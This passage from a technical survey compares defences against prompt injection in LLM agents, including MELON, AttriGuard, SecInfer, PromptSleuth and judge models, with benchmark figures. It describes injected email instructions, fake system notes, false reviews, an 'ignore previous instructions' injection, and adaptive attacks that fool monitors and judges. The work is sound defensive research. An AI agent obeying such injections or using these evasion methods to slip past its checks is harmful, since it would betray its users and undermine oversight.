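In a sample of 1,000 text inputs, raising the number of copies from 2 to 32 increased the share of attacks flagged by the combined policy from 66% to 100%. More copies also cause more false alarms, because JailGuard acts on the single largest divergence. For most mutators, accuracy peaked at between 6 and 14 copies and then declined. Zhang and colleagues recommend eight, or four to six when resources are limited, and describe the loss from using fewer as slight. Eight copies took one or two seconds when the model processed them together,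 and cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. This delay and cost would recur for every page an agent reads.

The harmless inputs in these tests also differ from what a web agent reads. They came from instruction datasets, and some are very short. The Antarctica question has 66 characters, so random insertion at 0.5% per character would leave about 72% of its copies unchanged. Each copy of a 5,000-character web page would get about 25 insertions, some of which could land in a price or a name. Template jailbreaks are long, so part of JailGuard's success at separating attacks from harmless inputs may come from this difference in length. The false alarm rate on clean web pages could be quite different from 14%.

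### Other models and unseen attacks

Zhang and colleagues recommend generating the answers with the same model that JailGuard protects. A much weaker model may give erratic answers to altered prompts and cause many false alarms. The researchers chose the thresholds for two models, and a defender using a different model would have to choose new ones. Accuracy on text inputs stayed around 80% for most mutators with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.1, so the exact value may not matter much on GPT-3.5. The mix of mutators matters more. Accuracy fell by about three points when the same three mutators were chosen with random probabilities, and by seven when a different set of three was used.

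They also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 100 attacks, and each mutator detected between 2 and 13 percentage points more of them than with GPT-3.5. This is encouraging, but they had selected the attacks because they succeeded against GPT-3.5. GPT-4o may have refused more of the jailbreaks, and JailGuard counts an attack as detected when every answer is a refusal. The test included no harmless inputs, so it could not measure JailGuard's false alarm rate with GPT-4o.

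Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack targets only how JailGuard chooses important sentences. The attacker adds harmless text full of repeated words, so that JailGuard applies its heavier changes there instead of to the attack. Across 200 attack prompts, detection fell from 90% to 84% with targeted replacement and from 84% to 82.5% with targeted insertion. They conclude that JailGuard resists adaptive attacks because the attacker can't predict where the random changes will fall. They didn't test an attack that makes this prediction unnecessary because its instruction works despite the changes, for example by being repeated on the page in several forms. They acknowledge that their results may not hold for attack methods outside their dataset.

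## The opposite test: change the task and look for what stays the same

The consistency check and JailGuard can both miss an injection that works in every run. MELON looks for actions that persist when the task changes, so the injections that work most reliably should be the easiest to catch.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their unread email, and the agent tries to send an invoice to an unfamiliar address. The defender runs the agent again on the same emails with an unrelated task. If it tries to send the invoice again, the action probably came from the emails, which were there both times. If the user had asked the agent to send the invoice, the agent would have had no reason to send it under the new task.

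In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues put this in terms of probability. Let a be the agent's next action, s the user's task, h the agent's earlier actions, x clean content and x' contaminated content. When an injection succeeds,

P(a | s, h, x') ≈ P(a | x').

In other words, the action is about as likely without the user's task as with it. On clean content, they expect P(a | s, h, x) to be much larger than P(a | x), because the agent's action depends on the task.

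The approach also needs only one extra run, and nobody has to write task variants or decide which answers are compatible. MELON compares tool calls, which are easier to compare than summaries because they have names and parameters. It does this before a call executes, in time to stop an email or a payment.

### How MELON builds its second run

Simply deleting the user's task doesn't work well. A model that sees only a series of past tool outputs may treat them as examples to imitate and produce plausible but arbitrary calls. Those calls could match the user's task by accident or fail to match the injected one. Zhu and colleagues therefore give the second run, which they call the masked run, a task of its own. At each step after the agent has received some tool outputs:

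1. The system removes the user's task and the agent's earlier actions. It merges all the tool outputs so far into one text and presents this as the contents of a file.
2. It adds a neutral prompt asking the model to summarise the file, but to follow any instructions in it first. Two worked examples show the model how to respond to a text with instructions and a text without them.
3. The same model generates its next action from this input. The system doesn't execute any tool calls in that action, but it adds them to a cache.
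4. The original run proposes its own next calls, and the system holds them back.
5. The system compares every proposed call with every cached call, including those from earlier steps. If any similarity is above 0.8, it stops the agent.

To compare two calls, the system writes each as a short text, converts the texts into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model, and takes their cosine similarity. For emails it compares only the recipients, so two emails can still match if their subject lines or messages differ. For payments it compares the recipient and the amount, and for other tools it compares all the parameters.

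The prompt is neutral about the task's subject but encourages the model to follow any instructions it finds, which makes the masked run more likely to act on an injection. Zhu and colleagues decided against raising an alarm whenever the masked run produces a call, because many injections fail in the original run, and stopping the agent in those cases would interrupt the user's work for no reason.

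### An email example

In this invented example, a user asks the agent to summarise today's unread emails and check whether the user is free at three o'clock. One email contains an instruction to send the latest invoice to archive@example.net. The runs might go as follows.

| Step | Original run proposes | Masked run proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read today's unread emails | Nothing, as there are no tool outputs yet | The call goes ahead |
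| 2 | Check the calendar for three o'clock | Send an email to archive@example.net | No match, so the call goes ahead |
| 3 | Send an email to archive@example.net | Nothing new | The call matches the cached one from step 2, and the system stops the agent |

The cache is needed because the two runs can reach the injected task at different times. The original run still has to do the user's task, while the masked run can start on the injected one immediately.

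If the emails contained no injected instructions, the masked run would only write a summary. The cache would stay empty, and the agent could send any email the user had asked for.

### AttriGuard weakens the content instead

MELON is one form of counterfactual re-execution, which means running the agent again with one condition changed to see whether an action depended on it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the user's task and weakens the instructions in the content. Calls that the content induced should then disappear, while calls that the user's task supports should remain.

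They define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the content on a call c at step t:

CE_t(c) = log p_t(c) − log p_t⁽⁰⁾(c).

p_t(c) is the probability that the agent proposes c after reading the real content. p_t⁽⁰⁾(c) is the same probability for an imaginary version of the content that supplies the same facts but has no extra influence on what the agent does. A large difference means the content drove the call. Commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and nobody can construct the imaginary version perfectly, so AttriGuard approximates the test by rewriting the text and repeating the agent's next step once.

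A second language model rewrites the text at one of three levels. The weakest turns structured text that resembles a tool call into ordinary prose. The middle level, which is the default, also puts instructions into the third person, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." The strongest also weakens claims that an action is necessary.

The repeat uses the same user task and record of past actions as the original run, but replaces the original content with the rewritten version. Keeping the past actions fixed prevents small differences in planning from building up over many steps. AttriGuard checks whether the repeat produced a call to the same tool. If it did and the parameters match, the original call goes ahead. If only the parameters differ, a language model judges whether the original call is still consistent with the user's task. AttriGuard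 blocks a call that fails these checks, returns a warning to the agent, and lets it continue, whereas MELON ends the whole run.

In the email example, the rewritten message would report that someone wants the invoice sent to archive@example.net. The user asked only for a summary and a calendar check, so the agent should not try to send that email in the repeat run, and AttriGuard would therefore block the original call.

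The original run still uses the unaltered content because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini work from the rewritten content alone, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 62% of clean tasks, compared with 71% under AttriGuard. Rewriting was much less effective in the *INFUSE* tests on command-line agents. The agents, attacks and rewriting prompts all differed, so AttriGuard's results may not carry over to that setting.

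### Attack success and clean tasks

Both teams tested their defences mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools for banking, travel, Slack and office work. Zhu and colleagues used 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, each pairing a user task with an injected one. He and colleagues used 92 user tasks and 882 attack cases, after removing harms that need no tool call and cases where the user hands the decision entirely to untrusted content.

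The table gives averages over four fixed attack templates in each study. "Clean tasks" is the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present.

| Defence and tester | Model | Attack success, without → with defence | Clean tasks, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% |
| MELON, Zhu and colleagues | o3-mini | 15.8% → 1.0% | 57.7% → 50.5% |
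| MELON, Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% |
| MELON, He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0.3% | 57.6% → 54.3% |
| MELON, He and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5% → 10.5% | 59.8% → 54.3% |
| AttriGuard, He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% |
| AttriGuard, He and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 54.3% |

In the first set of Llama results, MELON stopped nearly every attack, but in the second it stopped only about a third of those that would otherwise have succeeded. The two tests used different sets of cases and attack templates that only partly overlap, and either difference might explain the gap. He and colleagues note that defences which do well on Gemini can do much worse on Llama, but that can't be the reason here because both tests used Llama. The 1.3% figure is probably not a safe guide to how MELON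 would perform elsewhere.

MELON also causes the agent to fail more clean tasks than false alarms can explain. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 78 of the 97 tasks without MELON and 66 with it. Zhu and colleagues counted nine false alarms, a rate of 9.3%, so at least three of the twelve lost tasks must have failed for another reason. Combining MELON with a reminder that repeats the user's task after each tool output raised the share of completed tasks to 76.3% and kept attack success at 0.3%.

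Gemini's result on clean tasks improved by almost ten percentage points with AttriGuard. A check that mostly blocks calls shouldn't make an agent more capable, so the gain may come from something else, possibly an instruction that He and colleagues added to both runs. It tells the agent to issue independent tool calls together. When they removed it in tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the share of completed clean tasks fell by about three percentage points.

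AttriGuard does worse on long tasks. On the travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama's performance without an attack fell by roughly 20%. Every legitimate call has to pass its own test, so the defence is more likely to block one by mistake during a longer task.

In tests, both defences made the agent much slower and increased its token use. Zhu and colleagues estimate that MELON doubles the bill for model calls but adds little delay if the two runs happen in parallel. When Wang and colleagues measured MELON on GPT-4o-mini, it took 1.9 times as long as the undefended agent and used 2.1 times as many input tokens. In the tests by He and colleagues, AttriGuard increased the average time per task from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama. It also roughly doubled the agent's token use on Llama, not counting the tokens for rewriting and judging.

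### What "provable" means in MELON's title

The full title of the MELON paper calls the defence provable, but the proof concerns an extended version with n masking prompts, such as requests to check grammar or classify sentiment. The system scores each masked run between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the original action, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ.

Let μ_B be the expected score for a benign action and μ_V the expected score for a hijacked one. Zhu and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far an average can stray from its expected value:

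- probability of a false alarm ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ_B)²)
- probability of a missed attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ_V − θ)²)

With μ_B = 0.3, μ_V = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 masking prompts, each bound is exp(−8), or about 0.03%. (The paper prints a slightly lower figure, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

The bounds hold only if μ_B is below the threshold and μ_V is above it. That amounts to assuming that hijacked actions usually persist when the task changes and benign actions usually don't, which is the claim in dispute. If an attacker can push μ_V below the threshold, adding more masking prompts makes the detector more likely to miss the attack.

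Hoeffding's inequality also requires the scores to be independent. Here the same model reads the same content every time, so an injection that fails under one masking prompt may well fail under the others.

The experiments used a single masking prompt at a time. With n = 1 and the same example values, the bound on each kind of error is 92%, which guarantees almost nothing. MELON's low attack success rates are therefore experimental results, and the proof doesn't guarantee similar rates against new attacks.

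### Why the two tests can both be right

The consistency check and MELON don't contradict each other, because they make different changes to the task.

| Test | What changes | Expected on clean content | Sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | The user's task has new wording but the same meaning | Answers stay compatible | Answers conflict |
| MELON | An unrelated task replaces the user's | Tool calls change | A tool call stays the same |

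The same agent can meet both expectations on the same clean page, but the tests can detect different injections. Let s_1 and s_2 be two task variants and s_0 the neutral prompt. If an injection makes the agent send the same email under all three, the consistency check finds no conflict, but MELON finds a match. If the injection works under s_1 but not s_2, the consistency check finds a conflict, but MELON would detect it only if it also worked under s_0. Combining the tests would still miss an injection that works under both variants but not under the neutral prompt.

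Like the consistency check, AttriGuard relies on legitimate results persisting after a change. But it changes the content, as JailGuard does, and treats a call that disappears as a warning sign.

### Instructions the user wants the agent to follow

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the content it reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to work through a to-do list on a web page. The masked run would follow the same list, so MELON would find matching calls and the system would stop the agent.

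All nine of MELON's false alarms with GPT-4o were of this kind. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, because the user has told the agent to carry out instructions that nobody has verified. This is a reasonable description of the to-do list, but it's less convincing for another of their examples, in which the user asks the agent to pay a particular bill. The bill specifies an account for the transfer, as bills usually do, and MELON flags the payment. A warning has some value, because anyone able to edit the file could redirect the money, but MELON would give the same warning about a genuine bill.

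AttriGuard should handle the genuine bill better. The repeat still includes the user's request to pay, and the rewritten bill still states the amount and account, so the payment should survive. But it should also survive if an attacker has changed the account number. The AttriGuard paper treats such cases as out of scope when the user has let untrusted content fully determine the action.

AttriGuard's scope includes partial delegation. If a user asks the agent to email Alice when a page is in English and Bob when it isn't, the page's language may determine which of them gets the email. The user hasn't authorized the page to add Carol, so AttriGuard should still block an email to her.

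Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, for tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. MELON reduced the success of attacks that exploit delegated authority to nearly zero. Both this result and the false alarms probably occur because MELON flags delegated instructions no matter who wrote them. A system could ask the user to confirm a flagged call instead of stopping the agent, but a user with many bills to pay would have to confirm many payments.

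### Harm without a tool call

MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't detect an attack that causes harm only through the agent's written answer. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed, and 48 were of this type. In ten others, the original run reused information it already had, while the masked run made a call to fetch it again, so the calls didn't match. The remaining eight involved invented information or calls to tools that didn't exist. AttriGuard excludes text-only attacks from its scope.

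The fake summary of New York in *Mind the Web* would therefore pass both defences, even though Shapira and colleagues intended the consistency check to detect this kind of harm.

Extending MELON to text would be difficult because it relies on benign behaviour changing when the user's task changes. That is a reasonable expectation for payments and emails, but the content of a good summary comes mostly from the page. MELON's neutral prompt is a request for a summary, so if the user also requested a summary of a clean page, the two runs would give similar answers and the system would raise a false alarm. A different neutral prompt, such as a request for a translation, would help only partly, because a translation contains the same facts.

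Zhu and colleagues tried comparing whole responses, including the text around the tool calls. With GPT-4o and their most effective attack template, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 17%. The two runs made matching calls, but the different text around those calls lowered the similarity score.

### Attacks that depend on the user's task

A more basic objection is that a hijacked action may depend on the user's task. *ARGUS* (2026) defines a context-aware injection as one written for the current task and aimed at the decision the contaminated content is supposed to inform.

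In the flight example, suppose the user asks the agent to book the cheapest flight, and the false review about withdrawn fares leads it to book D. MELON's masked run omits the request for a flight, and the review gives no instruction, so the agent has no reason to book anything and MELON finds no match. AttriGuard's rewriting preserves factual claims, including the false one, so the agent would probably book D again in the repeat run, and AttriGuard would allow the call. A consistency check might still find a conflict if another wording of the task led the agent to list all the fares.

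Results from AgentPI fit this reasoning. MELON nearly eliminated attacks that made GPT-4o-mini call an unauthorised tool, but it gave little protection against attacks that altered a parameter, faked the facts behind an if-then decision, or corrupted a calculation. In those cases, the agent still does the user's task but does it wrongly.

Defenders can reply that such attacks are harder to prepare and achieve less. The attacker has to guess the task in advance and can trigger only actions that the task might plausibly produce. A false airline review can raise the price of a ticket, but it won't get the agent to email an invoice to a stranger. A defence that confined attackers to this kind of influence would still be useful.

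MELON doesn't reliably stop adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.3-70B, and about three-quarters of their attacks succeeded even though the attacker had no explicit knowledge of the defence. In a similar test on Gemini by He and colleagues, the attacker knew both the defence and the user's task. About four in five attacks succeeded against MELON, although none of the fixed attack templates had worked on the same cases.

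Fewer than one in ten adaptive attacks succeeded against AttriGuard on either Gemini or Llama. The test had only 61 cases per model, and the team that designed AttriGuard ran it. They also used the strongest level of rewriting, while the results for fixed attacks and clean tasks come from the middle level. On GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest level reduced the share of clean tasks completed from 71% to 68%, so the extra protection probably makes agents slightly less useful.

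Every attack that beat AttriGuard had the same injected task, to visit a particular website. An agent looking for information could reasonably visit that site as part of the user's task, so it still made the call when the content merely mentioned the site. The fake system note in *Mind the Web* similarly made the injected task look like part of the user's task.

*PIArena* tested an extreme case in which the injected text contained false information relevant to the user's question and might include no instruction. Without a defence, 81% of these attacks succeeded. With seven of the eight defences tested, between 44% and 82% still succeeded. The eighth stopped almost all the attacks but also failed every clean task. *PIArena* did not test MELON or AttriGuard, but neither can check whether information is false.

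## Judging outputs against the task instead of against each other

SecInfer tests each answer against the user's task. In the consistency check, matching answers count as a good sign, but a strong injection can push every answer the same way. If the user wants the topic of a news article and the agent replies "negative", the agent has gone wrong, however many other runs gave the same reply.

### Why a majority can be wrong

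Self-consistency is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and the system returns the most common answer. Suppose the model is wrong 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that three or more of five attempts are wrong is about 16%, and the wrong attempts will often differ from one another, so the correct answer is usually the most common.

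Liu and colleagues argue that methods like this assume errors are independent and benign, whereas an injection biases the model towards a particular wrong result. If an injection has an 80% chance of hijacking each answer, at least three of the five answers will be hijacked about 94% of the time, and the hijacked answers will match. The five draws may be independent for any given page, but across pages their errors are correlated because they have a common cause, so one hijacked answer is a reason to expect more. Voting suppresses an injection that works less than half the time but makes a stronger one more reliable.

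Liu and colleagues tested self-consistency on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Their injection contains a false statement that the user's task is finished, an instruction to ignore previous instructions, and a new task. The table shows their results averaged over six target tasks. These averages are rough because the tasks use different scoring measures.

| Method | Attack success | User's task, under attack | User's task, clean content |
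|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70% | 7% | 54% |
| Self-consistency | 41% | 20% | 57% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 29% | 28% | 47% |
| Best-of-N | 13% | 45% | 57% |
| SecInfer | 0% | 54% | 58% |

Attack success here measures how well the response completes the injected task. It leaves out responses in which the model attempted that task and got it wrong, so the true share of hijacked answers is probably higher.

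Voting helped, but attacks succeeded more often against it than against a single answer with step-by-step reasoning. Best-of-N also samples several answers, but it scores each one with a reward model trained to predict human preferences and returns the highest-scoring one. Replacing the vote with a score cut attack success by about two-thirds. This is good evidence for judging answers individually, because the reward model wasn't designed to resist injections.

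A defender could try to make errors less correlated by using several models. Shapira and colleagues suggest letting an agent act only if most of the models propose similar actions, but they warn that the models may share weaknesses. Their tests support this warning. Fake login pages and attacks that stopped the agent from working succeeded in 90–100% of trials on every model they used to run the same web agent, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

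*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), however, reports that agents that reason before acting decide whether to follow an injection during that reasoning, rather than when they read it. If so, an agent could follow an injection in one run and ignore it in another run on the same page, and agreement between runs would be more informative than Liu and colleagues suppose.

### How SecInfer chooses an answer

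By default, SecInfer has the model answer five times, each time with a system prompt drawn at random from a set of five. Every prompt instructs the model to reason briefly before its final answer. One tells it to break the question down, and another to interpret the question "in a slightly different way than usual". This last instruction comes close to rewording the task, although the user's own words stay the same. Because prompts can repeat, five answers use only about 3.4 different prompts on average.

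The aim is to get at least one answer that the injection hasn't affected. The model's reasoning also provides evidence of an injection. For example, a hijacked summary might mention that the model has now been told to send users to a particular link.

When the task has a fixed set of allowed answers, SecInfer checks each response against the task by discarding any that doesn't give an allowed answer, then takes a majority vote among the rest.

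An open-ended task has no list of allowed answers. SecInfer converts each response into a vector and groups similar vectors into clusters, without fixing the number of clusters in advance. If e_i is the vector for response r_i, and c_j is the average vector in cluster C_j, the cluster's representative is

r̃_j = the response r_i in C_j with the smallest ‖e_i − c_j‖.

A second language model, the judge, then reads the user's instruction and the representatives. It picks the one that best fits the instruction, or none if they are all unsuitable. Each cluster has one representative regardless of its size, so four hijacked answers in the same cluster count no more than one correct answer.

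This works only if the hijacked and correct answers end up in different clusters. Two recommendations that differ only in the airline's name might share a cluster. The judge would then receive only one of them, probably the more common one.

### Four hijacked answers out of five

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the user asks for the topic of a news item about unskilled jobs disappearing in Britain. The options are A (world news), B (sports), C (business), and D (science and technology). The injected instruction is to ignore this question and classify the sentiment of a hostile film review. Four of the five responses are "negative", and the other is C.

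Self-consistency would return "negative" by four votes to one. SecInfer discards those four responses because "negative" isn't an option, so C wins with one vote. Liu and colleagues also show the judge handling the same case. Clustering leaves one response for each answer, and the judge picks C because that response's reasoning addresses the user's question.

A consistency check could also raise an alarm here, since four of the ten pairs conflict. If the fifth answer had been "negative" too, no pairs would have conflicted, but the judge could still have rejected all five answers. The rule for fixed options would then be less helpful, because every option would have zero votes and SecInfer breaks ties at random. A defender who wanted a detector could treat a tie at zero votes as an alarm instead of returning a guess.

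### The tests of SecInfer

Liu and colleagues tested SecInfer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Three of the six target tasks were multiple-choice, and the other three had free-form answers. The eight injected tasks included spam detection, sentiment analysis, grammar correction, summarisation, and printing "COMPROMISE". Five of the seven existing attacks used fixed templates. The other two, GCG and the similar NeuralExec, needed access to the model's weights, so they ran only on the two open models.

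Across these combinations of model, attack and target task, the attack success rate ranged from 25% to 87% without a defence and never exceeded 2% with SecInfer.

On the multiple-choice tasks, attack success had to be zero, because SecInfer can return only A, B, C or D and none of the injected tasks has one of those letters as its answer. An attacker who knew the format could tell the model to answer B. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SecInfer doesn't work when the user's task and the injected task share the same set of allowed answers.

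The share of questions the system answers correctly is more informative. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, SecInfer with Llama got 72% right on clean passages and 64% under the strongest template attack, but only 34% under GCG. The attacker rarely got the intended answer but often prevented the user from getting a correct one. When Meta-SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to resist injections, generated the five answers instead, SecInfer got 65% right under GCG. Meta-SecAlign alone got almost none right under the same attack.

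For agents, SecInfer generates five candidate actions at each step, and the judge picks the one that best fits the user's task. The agent carries out only that action, so a purchase, for example, happens only once. On InjecAgent, a benchmark for unauthorised tool calls, attack success fell from 37–68% to at most 2%, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether the agent still does its job. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 21% to 2%, while the share of clean tasks completed went from 40% to 39%. The AgentDojo test used one attack template and two injected tasks, and it focused on the Slack tasks because Qwen3-8B did badly on the others.

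SecInfer took 0.61 seconds per question on one high-end GPU, compared with 0.09 seconds without a defence. Self-consistency took about as long, so SecInfer's better results didn't come from extra computation. Generating the five answers on five GPUs reduced the time to 0.22 seconds. An agent would have this delay at every step.

### Comparing tasks instead of outputs

Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, do not use outputs. They argue that it is hard to define a reliable test for injection from outputs alone, because different models can produce entirely different outputs from the same input and smaller models are especially erratic. This objection to the consistency check also applies to SecInfer's judge.

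PromptSleuth uses a language model to summarise, in a few words each, the tasks an application is supposed to do and the tasks requested in its input. The model then labels each pair as related or unrelated. For an email assistant, "send email" is related to "email management". PromptSleuth raises an alarm at "send API token", because sending an API token, a kind of password for software, is unrelated to managing email. Rewording an injection shouldn't help the attacker much, because the summary of its task should stay the same.

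The check needs no extra runs of the agent. It took 1.8 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini, only slightly longer than a trivial query, but 13.6 seconds with GPT-5-mini. On AgentDojo, PromptSleuth missed 5.3% of attacks with GPT-4.1-mini and 3.4% with GPT-5-mini, with false alarm rates below 3% for both. On the designers' own benchmark, both versions missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks, but the false alarm rate was 14.5% with GPT-4.1-mini and about 0.1% with GPT-5-mini.

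Wang and colleagues recommend GPT-4.1-mini for practical use because it is faster. Its false alarms came from clean inputs that contained several tasks, where it misclassified part of the data as an injected task. Web pages often contain instructions such as "subscribe", "log in" or "book now", so the false alarm rate for a web agent could be high.

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid such alarms by checking which instructions the model intends to follow. Its system, IntentGuard, makes a reasoning model list those instructions as it works, then searches the input for their source. It raises an alarm if any of them came from untrusted content. A professor's homework directions in an email cause no alarm unless the model plans to act on them.

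On a benchmark of web tasks, IntentGuard reduced the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100% to 8.5% on Qwen3-32B, and Kang and colleagues report no false alarms. The method depends on the model listing its intentions accurately. IntentGuard also needs an instruction to trace, and PromptSleuth needs a task to summarise. Neither therefore has much to detect in a false review that only misstates some fares.

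### A judge that never sees the page

Shapira and colleagues propose, but did not test, a judge that receives only the user's task and the agent's next action. It checks whether the action follows from the task before the agent carries it out. The judge never reads the web page, so an injection there can't reach it directly. They also withhold the agent's reasoning, because an agent that has accepted a fake system note may repeat the note's argument there.

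Google has built a similar judge into Chrome. Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025) reports that it runs on Gemini, Google's language model. Google calls it the User Alignment Critic and says it receives only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered web content. It can veto an action and send the planning model the reason. Google acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner but argues that its job is simpler, since it only has to approve or reject actions.

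The judge may not be fully isolated from the attacker's text, because the attacker may have written the body of a proposed email or the web address of a proposed visit. Withholding these details from the judge would reduce its exposure, but it then couldn't distinguish a normal email from one that leaks a password.

Paying a bill from a file, which caused a false alarm in MELON, is also hard to assess for a judge that is given only the request and the payment. In the version in *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the account number is unfamiliar, and the judge can't determine from those two inputs whether it belongs to the bill. Agent-Sentry therefore also gives its judge an excerpt from the file, inside tags that mark it as data. The judge checks whether the number comes from the file's ordinary content or from a passage that contains commands.

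*PlanGuard* (2026) makes a similar compromise. An isolated planner lists the actions that the user's instruction requires, and the system approves any action that exactly matches one on the list. If the parameters differ, a second model reads the agent's reasoning to decide whether the difference is harmless.

SecInfer's judge also reads the reasoning. When Liu and colleagues showed the judge only the final answers, SecInfer resisted attacks less well and answered fewer questions correctly. This result and the advice of Shapira and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The reasoning helps the judge recognise crude injections unrelated to the task, but it could mislead the judge if the injection gives a believable reason for the wrong action, as a fake system note does.

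### Deceiving the judge

Two of Liu and colleagues' six adaptive attacks target the judge, which the attacker must reach through the first model. The injected text tells that model to include an instruction in its answer telling the judge to choose that answer. In the stronger version, the attacker optimises the text against both models, with full access to them. The handwritten version never succeeded on the free-form questions, and the optimised one succeeded 1–3% of the time.

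The other four attacks instead tried to suppress the model's reasoning or to hijack more of the five answers. Among attacks that left the original passage in place, the most damaging on free-form questions was one where the attacker knew SecInfer's system prompts. It still succeeded only 3–6% of the time, but the system answered just 5–12% of the questions correctly, compared with 52–72% on clean content. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the prompts secret helps, which is a weakness in a defence meant to withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

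These results are encouraging for the judge, but SecInfer's designers ran the attacks themselves and used small models. MELON's designers also reported that attacks very rarely succeeded, but other researchers' attacks later succeeded against it about three-quarters of the time. SecInfer needs a similar test by outside researchers.

A judge's ordinary mistakes can also do harm. SecInfer answered 75% of clean SQuAD questions correctly with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but only 53% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attack success was only 4% even with the weaker judge, so that judge did more damage by rejecting or overlooking correct answers than by accepting hijacked ones.

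### False answers that fit the task

SecInfer's judge isn't given the source passage. Its instructions are to assess whether each response is plausible and to prefer answers that are relevant, precise and confident, but a false answer can easily have all three qualities.

In the attack that made Operator summarise New York instead of a page about European cities, the user had asked for a summary of the page. A summary of New York looks reasonable to anyone who can't see the page, so if all five answers described New York, the judge would have no reason to reject them. This is probably why Shapira and colleagues don't recommend their own judge against misleading content. A judge that could read the page might notice the mismatch, but the injection could then reach it too.

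SecInfer did much worse when the injected task was the same type as the target task. For sentiment analysis, attack success fell only from 90% to 79%. For summarisation, it fell from 0.38 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this score probably measures overlap with the attacker's intended summary rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. Liu and colleagues report no other figures for summarisation as the user's task, although they give web summaries as a main reason for developing the defence. PromptSleuth has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues note that "book the cheapest hotel" and "book the most expensive hotel" are almost the same task once a model has summarised them.

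An output can also satisfy both the user and the attacker, so *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) scores the user's task and the attack separately. When the outcome is free text, the benchmark asks a judge a specific yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a certain claim. Testers can write that question because they planted the injection, but a defender doesn't know what to ask. A judge that only checks whether an answer completes the user's task would approve a good summary with a malicious link at the end.

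Comparing answers may work better than judging them when the false answer is plausible. *SecPO* (2026) describes a medical agent with an instruction injected into its tool description, telling it to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Meta-SecAlign followed the instruction and diagnosed nonspecific proctitis, an inflammation of the rectum, when the reference diagnosis was haemorrhoids. A judge that saw only the request and the diagnosis would have little basis for rejecting the diagnosis. A consistency check would give a doctor a reason to look again if the injection failed for even one wording of the request.

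## Whether injections survive a change of wording

The consistency check can catch only injections that fail under some wordings of a task, while MELON relies on injections that persist. A defender therefore needs to know which kind is more common, and which kind attackers would write if they expected the check.

### Reliable and unreliable injections

If an injection works on each of n task variants independently with probability p, the chance of mixed answers is again 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the results for five variants, assuming the comparator detects every conflict and a single conflict triggers an alert. The last column covers only cases where the injection hijacks the answer to the user's own wording.

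| Chance of working on one variant | Mixed answers | Five hijacked answers | Hijacked answers to the user's wording that the check flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 94% | 3% | 94% |
| 80% | 67% | 33% | 59% |
| 95% | 23% | 77% | 19% |
| 99% | 5% | 95% | 4% |

The check catches unreliable injections but misses reliable ones. Mixed answers are also uncommon at the top of the table, but this matters less because an injection that works 5% of the time seldom affects the answer the user receives. In almost four out of five alarms at that rate, the answer to the user's own wording is correct, so the alarm mainly warns about the page.

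A stricter rule for raising the alarm makes the check catch far fewer injections. If more than half of the pairs of answers must conflict, five answers have to split three to two. The chance of an alarm then falls from 67% to 26% for an injection that works 80% of the time, and from 23% to 2% for one that works 95% of the time.

More variants help, but the number needed rises quickly with the injection's success rate. To get mixed answers at least 90% of the time, a defender needs 11 variants for an injection that works 80% of the time, 45 for one that works 95% of the time, and 230 for one that works 99% of the time. Few users would wait or pay for 45 runs of an agent.

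### Runs that succeed or fail together

The formula assumes independent runs, but every run reads the same injected text, so their outcomes are probably correlated, as they are in majority voting.

One simple way to model this is to suppose that, with probability ρ, the injection has the same outcome on every variant, and that otherwise the runs are independent. The correlation between any two runs is then ρ, and the chance of mixed answers is

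(1 − ρ)(1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ).

With p = 0.5 and five variants, the chance of mixed answers falls from 94% with no correlation to 47% when the correlation ρ is 0.5, and to 9% when ρ is 0.9. Adding variants can't raise the chance above 1 − ρ. With p = 0.8, 11 variants produce mixed answers 91% of the time when ρ is 0, but only 46% of the time when ρ is 0.5.

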